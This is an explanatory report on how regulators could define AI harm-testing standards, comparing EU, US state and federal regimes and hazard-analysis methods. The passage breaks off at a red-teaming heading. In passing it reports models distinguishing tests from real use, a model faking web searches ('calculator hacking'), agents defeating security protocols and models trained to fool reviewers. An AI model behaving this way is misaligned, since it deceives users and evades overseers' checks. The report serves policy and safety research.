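# Testing standards for AI harms: how regulators could define and verify that a model's possible harms have been understood

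## What is a testing standard, and what must one for AI specify?

A testing standard specifies what to test, how to test it, what result is good enough and who does the checking, so that different testers of the same product reach comparable verdicts. Outsiders already check consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains in this way. AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies. A government that wants AI models tested for harm has to write its own standard or adopt an existing one, and either way it has to decide what the standard must specify.

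Bicycle helmets are a familiar example. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets the rules for helmets sold in the United States, and its *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* summarizes them. A tester takes at least eight helmets of each size and keeps two at room temperature, two in the cold, two in heat of about 50 °C and two under water, all for at least four hours. The tester then fits each helmet to an artificial head with a sensor inside and drops it from about two metres onto a flat anvil, or from a little over one metre onto a hemispherical or kerb-shaped anvil. The helmet fails if the sensor records a peak above 300 g (300 times the acceleration of gravity) in any drop of any sample.

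People who argue about AI testing often confuse four things that are separate in the helmet case. The law is the Consumer Product Safety Act, and a helmet that fails any of the requirements violates it. The technical standard is the test procedure, including its anvils, temperatures and limit. CPSC wrote this standard into federal regulation, but a legislature can also refer to one from an industry body. The evaluation is the laboratory work, which yields measurements. The certificate is a statement that the product complies, and a helmet carries it on a label. CPSC's *FAQs* explain that for children's products, an outside laboratory does the testing but the manufacturer or importer issues the certificate.

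The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. An auditor of a helmet maker would go through the test records, which CPSC staff can also demand within 48 hours. An auditor of an AI company might confirm a single claim, such as how much computation went into training a model, or judge the company's whole way of working. Brundage and colleagues count both as auditing, and add that there must first be meaningful standards to audit against. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) argues that using terms like "audit" loosely allows "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores the real risks.

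### The vocabulary

An AI *model* is a trained network, a program that takes an input such as a question or a picture and computes an output. The *system* is the model together with its tools, standing instructions, safeguards and user interface. Testers have to know which of the two they are testing, because a model that may do little damage when it can only produce text may do a good deal with a web browser and a command line. Widening the test also makes it less precise. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from the US broadcaster NPR, Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that each step from model to system to several systems acting together adds sources of variance.

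*General-purpose* models, such as those behind the well-known chatbots, can do many kinds of task and were not built for one intended use. The most capable of them at any time are called *frontier* models. Brundage and colleagues include systems no more than a year behind the best, while laws often define the category by the amount of computation used in training.

A *hazard* is a possible source of damage, a *harm* is the damage, and *risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. For a cyclist, the kerb is a hazard and a fractured skull is a harm. For an AI model, the ability to write working attack code is a hazard, and a hospital losing the use of its computers in an attack is a harm. The risk depends on many factors outside the model, including how many people would try such an attack and whether they could have carried it out without the model.

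An *evaluation* of an AI model is a planned test of what it can do or tends to do. Typically, researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A *benchmark* is an evaluation that gives every model the same fixed tasks. In *red teaming*, people or programs search for harmful behaviour and can adapt their tests to what they find. To reach a decision, a regulator also needs an *acceptance criterion*, a rule for judging from test results and other evidence whether the risk is tolerable. The simplest kind is a pass mark, such as the helmet's 300 g.

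### Seven things to fix

A testing standard has to settle seven matters. The helmet rule has an answer to each.

| What a standard must fix | The answer in the US helmet rule |
|---|---|
| Which products it covers | Headgear that sellers market as protection for cyclists, even among other uses |
| Which harms count | Head injury from a fall or crash |
| How testers search for those harms | CPSC settled this in advance, with three anvil shapes and four storage conditions |
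| How they run the tests | Eight samples of each size, set impact speeds, a sensor in the artificial head |
| What result is acceptable | No peak above 300 g, and straps that stretch 30 mm at most |
| Who verifies it | The maker or importer certifies, and CPSC staff can demand the records |
| When the verdict lapses, and what follows a failure | After an impact the owner should return or destroy the helmet; a helmet that fails the tests violates the Act |

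Even here some judgement remains. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), CPSC tests for a "worst case" combination of conditions, which may differ from one helmet to the next. But the row on searching for harms makes the table easy to fill in, because someone has already worked out how riders hit the ground and designed the anvils to match. Laboratories don't have to look for new kinds of fall. General-purpose models lack this advantage because they work in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

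Suppose a regulator requires developers to test whether their models can help with cyberattacks, and the standard carefully specifies six of the seven matters but leaves one open.

If a standard leaves coverage open, the developer may decide that the rule reaches only models on public sale and keep a stronger, untested model for its own staff. A standard can also set a threshold for coverage that companies cannot easily see. The voluntary federal review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 applies to models above a threshold on a classified benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. When the framework was ready in August, officials would not comment on whether they would publish it, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies that were not briefed could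 face a complicated choice about opting in. Coverage can also be too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of New York City's 2021 audit law for AI hiring tools, whose scope appears too narrow to have changed much of what employers do.

A testing standard must define harms precisely, because a vague description can cover several different ones. "Help with cyberattacks" could mean that a beginner obtains working malicious software, that an expert finds unknown flaws much faster, or that the model breaks into a computer nobody asked it to touch. In April 2026, a preview of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A regulator would learn little about that ability from a test designed around beginners, however well the laboratory ran it.

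If a standard doesn't specify how to search for harms, a developer can run a list of old hacking puzzles, and the result will cover only the tricks on that list. The same model may solve few puzzles in one attempt without tools and many more when it can execute code and try a hundred times. A pass mark therefore means little unless the standard also specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability (*elicitation*). Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

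A standard may lack a criterion for judging the result. If a model solves 40 puzzles out of 100, the developer can call that reassuring while a critic calls it alarming, and the standard provides no basis for settling the disagreement. Another standard may set a limit of 50 puzzles but not specify who verifies the result. The developer could then run the test several times and report the run that came in under the limit.

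Finally, the standard must specify how long a verdict remains valid. If a model passes in March and its developer connects it to a tool that scans networks for weak points in April, the March certificate no longer describes the current system. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds. Similarly, under CPSC's *Periodic Testing* rules, an accepted outside laboratory must retest children's products in continuous manufacture every one to three years. CPSC also requires new testing and a new certificate after a material change to the product. Someone would have to define a material change for AI systems, which developers may alter every week. And if failing has no consequences, a developer can ignore the report that the other six parts of the standard produce.

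### Tested, understood, acceptable

A certificate for an AI model could mean that the developer ran the required tests, that somebody understands the harms the model could cause, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. People tend to conflate these three claims in public debate.

The helmet label certifies only that the product meets the standard, and the helmet must also carry a warning that no helmet can protect against all possible impacts. Buyers can accept this limited claim because CPSC decided, when it wrote the rule, which impacts matter and how much acceleration to tolerate. The manufacturer needs only to show that acceleration in the drop tests stayed below the limit. Nobody has made the equivalent decisions in advance for a general-purpose model.

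In practice, one of these claims can be true without the others. A laboratory can run every test on its list and still understand little, since it is very hard to make sure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test, as Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR. A developer that has watched its model write many working attacks may understand the harm well, and a regulator may find the risk unacceptable for that reason. Companies also accept risks that they do not understand. In 2025, several could not rule out, from their tests before release, that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues record. That may have been sensible, but the safeguards did not establish whether the models could give novices that help.

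Of the three claims, "the harms are understood" is the hardest to define. An auditor can check the logs to confirm that a test took place. Whether a risk is acceptable is contested, but someone with authority can set a limit and answer for it. There is no obvious point at which harms count as understood, because a tester who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place, and no one can list the harms that no one has thought of. It is also unclear whether the developer, the evaluator or the regulator must understand the harms, and in what detail. A regulator who wants to certify understanding would need to replace the word with something an outsider can observe, and the replacement will probably capture only part of what people mean by it.

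These questions have become urgent because demand for outside audits has grown faster than agreement on rules for them. On 29 September 2026 the White House released a voluntary accord in which the promises made by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX included letting an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety controls. On 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for their minimum internal standards for the controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a plan for the companies to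 meet regularly and set standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

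## What testing do governments require today?

Most governments that regulate frontier models require developers to assess their own models and to tell the public or a regulator how they do it. A few laws also require an outside audit. Hardly any laws specify a test procedure or a passing result, though China's standard for generative AI services sets numerical pass marks. The table compares the main Western regimes as of early December 2026.

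| What a standard must fix | EU AI Act (binding) and Code of Practice (voluntary) | California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 (binding) | US federal review and White House Accord (voluntary) | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Frontier models; in California, above 10²⁶ operations | Models above a classified benchmark threshold; six companies signed the Accord | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with three tiers of developer |
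| Which harms count | Four listed risks, plus others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risks | Mainly cyberattacks in the review; unexpected access to computer systems in the Accord | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| How testers search for them | A structured process that the developer runs | The developer decides | Agencies and companies decide | The developer decides, and an evaluator reviews |
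| How they run the tests | "State of the art" methods, with some conditions in the Code | The developer decides | Agencies and companies decide | Evaluators propose methods; minimum requirements come later |
| What result is acceptable | The developer sets criteria in advance | The developer decides | Companies write minimum standards for their controls | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
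| Who verifies it | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | An independent auditor each year in Illinois; nobody outside in California | Federal agencies; auditors whom the companies hire | A yearly auditor, and a licensed evaluator for the largest developers |
| When the verdict lapses, and what follows a failure | Regular updates; fines | New reports for new or modified models; civil penalties in California | No legal penalty for staying out | Reports at least every six months; fines and emergency orders |

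### The European Union

The European Union has the most general binding duty to test. Its AI Act of 2024 applies this duty to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU's market and society. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in American laws, and the European Commission can designate other models. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

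These duties have applied to developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models directly or through experts it appoints, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 55 refers to standardised protocols but doesn't specify any. European standards bodies are supposed to supply them in a *harmonised standard*, a technical document that gives anyone who follows it a presumption of compliance. Until then, developers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and show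 compliance some other way.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers testing in more detail than any American law. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose. For each risk, they must run evaluations that elicit the model's full ability and compare the results with acceptance criteria they set themselves.

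Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own staff, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip outside evaluation if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How much outside evaluation the commitment produces therefore depends partly on the supply of evaluators, because developers may use the second exception often and in good faith if few groups can test for a given risk.

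### Voluntary testing in Washington

Congress has passed no law that requires anyone to test a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to stop a release. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, reached the first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let the institute access major new models before and after release.

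President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a second voluntary channel for testing. Roll Call (2026) reported that the order set up federal agency reviews of new frontier models, with up to 30 days of government access. The agencies finished the framework for these reviews in August.

The White House Accord of 29 September concerns the companies' own controls more than tests of particular models. According to CNA (2026), the six signatories agreed on 3 December to form internal safety teams by the end of the month, in addition to hiring auditors. They also agreed to announce a process for controls that monitor whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways. They "will aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance with the Accord by 31 January 2027, when their minimum standards for the controls are also due. The White House announced no required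 tests and no penalty for missing a deadline.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would replace much of this voluntary system with law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It is one of 11 bills they split from a 269-page draft on general AI policy (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

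The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes three tiers, in which each higher tier carries the duties of the lower ones:

- Every *frontier developer* would publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk.
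- A *large* developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. It would also publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with that framework.
- A *very large* developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending. It would also retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

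A company with a weak framework can pass the annual compliance audit by following that framework. The IVO, by contrast, would have to judge the framework itself, along with the company's governance and monitoring. Its assessment would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines harm narrowly. It counts only a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model helps someone develop or release a weapon, including a cyberweapon, with assistance that is not publicly available; it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or it evades the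 control of its developer or user. Harms that build up over many incidents do not count, however large the total. A harm that nobody could foresee would also be excluded, at least until something like it had happened.

The bill specifies very little about how to test. An organisation that wants a licence would submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and a new under secretary of commerce would decide whether the plan is adequate. The under secretary would also have 180 days after enactment to write minimum requirements for assessments. Methods could then change as models do, but two licensed IVOs could also test similar models differently. Whether their verdicts were comparable would depend on rules that have not yet been written.

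The bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending that determine coverage, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the Act would not cover those models until Congress amended it, even though the bill instructs the under secretary to take advances in efficiency into account.

If everyone used the full time allowed, mandatory assessments would begin at least a year and a half after enactment. The department would first have to write the licensing rules. Once the first IVO with capacity receives its licence, very large developers would have a year to retain one.

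In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The main change concerns *preemption*, the power of federal law to displace state law. The July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets. Trahan's 19 November outline would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but there was no full text by the end of the month. The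 bill expires unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The bill looks unlikely to pass quickly, even in the new Congress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a 1 December discussion in which a Republican state lawmaker from Utah and the head of a privacy group both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year. The third speaker, Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, expected some federal movement and argued that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. The association's members have an interest in delay, but the objection applies to the bill as introduced, which would require audits and assessments before anyone had settled the methods.

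### The American states

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers that have annual revenue over $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which describes how they set capability thresholds, test models against them and use third parties. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently still comply by reporting that.

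An analysis by the California Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to make developers safer and more accountable. Even so, a company that publishes a framework is legally bound to follow it, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if it doesn't. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which makes it harder to keep a stronger, unexamined model in-house. But the developer still chooses the tests and thresholds.

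Illinois's 2026 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. It sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. The Act also requires a published framework and reports on new or modified models. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and helped with the bill's language, calls the audit the foundation of the Act in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It compares AI auditors with accounting firms and describes their job as verifying that a company follows the law and its own safety protocols. An auditor can do much of this from records and interviews, without testing a model.

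Virginia has not required any audits so far. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

California has started to regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, and according to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq, neither requires any company to have an audit. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, which must open by December 2027. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in the state without registering. Audit reports must state their scope, results, limitations and remedies for any deficiencies. SB 813 adds a voluntary, more demanding tier for organisations that the state designates as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. Companies have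 some incentive to hire an IVO, because an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model.

AB 1405 and SB 813 define a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. This definition fits compliance reviews better than experiments on a model. A laboratory that measures whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen may not be conducting a covered audit if no state law requires the measurement. California could therefore end up with detailed rules for compliance auditors that don't cover many of the people who test models.

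Nine days after the two laws, Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought some deadlines forward by about a year and convened four outside experts. It cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols and apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products. The experts' advice went into a report that the state released on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings.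 State officials might also assign evaluators to companies and would gain emergency powers to shut a model down.

This plan comes closer to a testing standard than anything now in American law, because a public body would set the requirements and someone other than the developer would write the procedures. But it is only a recommendation. On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before his term ends (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), so they would have little more than two weeks to pass it.

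States can also withdraw testing duties. In May 2026, while lawsuits from the company xAI and the Justice Department were pending, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with one that relies on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a group that supports strong state rules, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

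### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a well-known government testing body with no statutory basis. It has tested many leading models before release because their developers agreed to give it access.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the accompanying decree sets the threshold for its safety rules at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must themselves identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report to the science ministry. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

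### Does any law require outside evaluation?

Some governments now require independent audits of AI developers or software, so the common claim in AI policy writing that no law requires outside evaluation of AI models is too broad. Illinois has enacted a requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier developers. In the EU, signatories to the Code have committed to using outside evaluators as part of showing that they meet a binding duty, and the Commission can examine a model without the developer's consent. New York City has required independent audits of hiring software since 2023.

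No American law in force appears to require developers to let outsiders test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before release. Illinois requires an audit of the company, which may not involve testing its models. The EU comes closest to requiring outside testing, but a developer can decline to sign the Code, and a signatory can use the exceptions. The difference between auditing a company and testing its models matters in debates over new bills, because a legislator who votes for "independent audits" may expect experiments on the model but get a review of the company's files.

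### What happened in New York City

New York City's hiring law has the longest record in practice of any mandate for outside AI audits. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

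Local Law 144 specifies a harm and a way to measure it, both of which the frontier laws leave open. The harm is unequal treatment by sex, race or ethnicity, and the measure is the *impact ratio*. The auditor calculates it by dividing the tool's selection rate for one group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with it, although the employer may have trouble under ordinary discrimination law.

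*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how employers responded. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would, for the audit summary and the notice. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than one in twenty, and notices from 13.

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or substantially outweighs it. Each employer decides whether its own tool fits that description, and doesn't have to publish the decision or the reasons for it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer whose audit turned out badly also has a reason to conclude that a human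 makes the real decision and that the law therefore doesn't cover its tool.

Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid coverage in this way. They are few, and laws such as SB 53 identify them by computation and revenue, which are less open to interpretation than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to register and the under secretary to publish a list of those registered, so outsiders could tell whether a missing audit had been required. Outsiders cannot make the same check for the federal review under Executive Order 14409 while the benchmark threshold stays classified.

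## How can a model's harms be anticipated?

New York City's hiring law could target a single harm, discrimination, because hiring software has one use and employers were discriminating between applicants long before they used software. A general-purpose model has many uses, so its testers must first work out what harms it might cause. They can start from a list of harms, analyse the system on paper, model particular scenarios, or have people and programs attack the model. They also need a way to judge how much they have missed.

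### Lists of known harms

Most testing starts from a list of possible harms. The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks, and developers keep longer lists of their own. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, from sexual content to deceiving users about the model's use of tools (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). For each category, a tester writes or collects prompts that might bring out the behaviour and counts how often it appears. This method requires few resources, and a regulator can use it to compare models because every tester looks for the same things.

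But a list contains only the harms its writers thought of. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model had begun using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". The deception is minor, but a tester working through a list would have had no reason to write a prompt for it.

A broadly worded entry can also leave gaps. Nonnecke (2024) warned in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* that an auditor's choice of how to test for a broad risk can leave other risks uninvestigated. For example, an auditor who tests for the Code's "harmful manipulation" by measuring political persuasion will not learn whether the model pressures lonely users into spending money.

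### Hazard analysis from engineering

Engineers often have to predict how a product will fail before anyone has used it. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual steps of one method, *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA). For each part of a system, engineers list what it is supposed to do, how it could fail, what could cause each failure and how that failure would affect the rest of the system. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it would be to detect, and multiply the scores into a *risk priority number*. They address the failures with the highest numbers first.

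A careful analysis can miss many possible failures. Experts had twice analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant, an AI tool that marks out organs and tumours on a scan and drafts a radiotherapy plan. They found 68 possible failures in one type of plan and later 290 across the wider workflow. Nair, Court and colleagues then had physicists, engineers and software developers ask language models for more (*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2026). The team discarded 44 of the 190 suggestions as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 possible failures that the earlier analyses had not identified.

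Most of the 79 failures were minor, but three exceeded 125, the team's threshold for high risk. The worst was that hospital staff might skip a manual quality check because they assumed the software had already done it. The experts scored it 8 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a risk number of 360. They were right not to trust the language models to rank the failures, because the models' average risk number was 110 and the experts' was 36. Language models seem useful here for finding more possible failures, with people judging how serious they are. If two expert reviews of a tool with one purpose missed 79 failures, a single review of a general-purpose model will probably miss many more.

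Multiplying scores can also give the worst outcomes a low priority. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to a model whose training rewards it for fooling human reviewers, so that it seems to share their goals but later takes harmful actions of its own. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as low and the chance of detection as extremely low. On ten-point scales, those ratings might be 10, 1 and 10, which multiply to a risk number of 100. That is below the radiotherapy team's threshold.

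FMEA also concentrates on the failures of individual parts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends it to tools, staff and groups of AI agents, but some harms occur when nothing has failed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to find these. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controller gets. For each control action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary or badly timed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies these steps to AI systems that escape human control, and points out that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly.

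Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, give the everyday example of an AI agent that manages a calendar with three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues an explanation that reveals the appointment, even though nobody attacked the system and each tool worked correctly.

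Doshi and colleagues look for such problems in advance by listing everyone the agent affects and what each person values, then turning each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Next they look for behaviour that could cause the loss, such as copying event details into an email, and write a rule against it. A program searched the possible sequences of actions in a formal model of the agent. It found the leak without the rules but not with them.

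The calendar agent was chosen because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent with a very wide scope. A regulator who required STPA for general-purpose models would face the same difficulty. A company that builds a calendar assistant can list the people it affects, but the developer of the underlying model can't, because it doesn't know what other companies will build with the model.

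### Scenarios, estimates and records

Hazard analysis identifies possible harms, with at best a rough score for how likely they are. To estimate the damage, analysts build a *risk model*, which follows one scenario from cause to harm and puts a number on each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the method keeps those that are plausible based on past attacks or expert judgement and adds a few new ones. Narrowing the list is unavoidable, but it favours attacks that resemble past ones.

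Suppose an amateur wants to lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. The numbers below are invented, and each chance is for an attacker who has completed the steps above it.

| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| Produce malicious software that works | 2% | 20% | 10 times |
| Avoid detection while it spreads | 25% | 30% | 1.2 times |
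| Lock the files and the backups | 40% | 40% | None |
| **Complete all four steps** | **0.02%** | **0.36%** | **18 times** |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. If amateurs make 1,000 attempts a year, they succeed about once in five years without the model and 3.6 times a year with it. If each success causes $500,000 in damage, the model raises the expected damage from $100,000 to $1.8 million a year.

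The software step has the largest effect, contributing a factor of 10 to the total factor of 18. If the true chance of completing this step with the model is 5% rather than 20%, the expected number of successes falls to 0.9 a year, and if it is 50%, the number rises to 9. Varying the estimated chance of avoiding detection from 25% to 35% only moves the result from 3 to 4.2. An evaluator with money for one experiment should therefore test whether amateurs can produce working software with the model's help.

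The table also holds the number of attempts fixed at 1,000. If easier attacks drew in ten times as many amateurs, successes would rise from 3.6 to 36 a year, as large a change as the software step makes. Experts find such numbers especially hard to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and asked security experts to estimate the numbers for one, a ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chance of completing a step.

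The experts followed a structured procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. Each one privately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons as a group and privately revised their estimates, which the researchers combined. The work is slow, with one scenario requiring 50 estimates from each expert in each round. Only nine of the 43 people the researchers approached agreed to take part. When their estimates were far from the group's view, some of the nine gave suitably wide ranges, but others hardly did so.

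To cover more scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different security experts. Its probability estimates came within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's. In two of the nine scenarios, attackers using October 2025 AI appeared to do less damage than attackers without it, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The risk models are more useful for showing which step matters and where experts disagree.

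Analysts can replace some of these guesses with measurements. In an *uplift study*, researchers give people a task with and without AI help and compare the results. For the ransomware scenario, they might recruit 100 amateurs, let half use the model, and count how many in each half produce working software on an isolated network. Murray and colleagues rate uplift studies and red teaming as the most comprehensive evidence for a risk model, but both methods are expensive, and their results apply to one model and go out of date quickly. An uplift study also tests only the task its designers chose, so it is unlikely to reveal a harm they didn't suspect.

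Records of past incidents can reveal harms that nobody suspected. They also supply the starting figures for risk models. For example, one analysis that Murray and colleagues draw on used more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks to choose representative attacks. For most other harms, there are still too few reports involving AI for statistical analysis. The records are also biased, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. And an incident is recorded only after it has hurt somebody, possibly through a model that the developer has since replaced.

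### Red teaming

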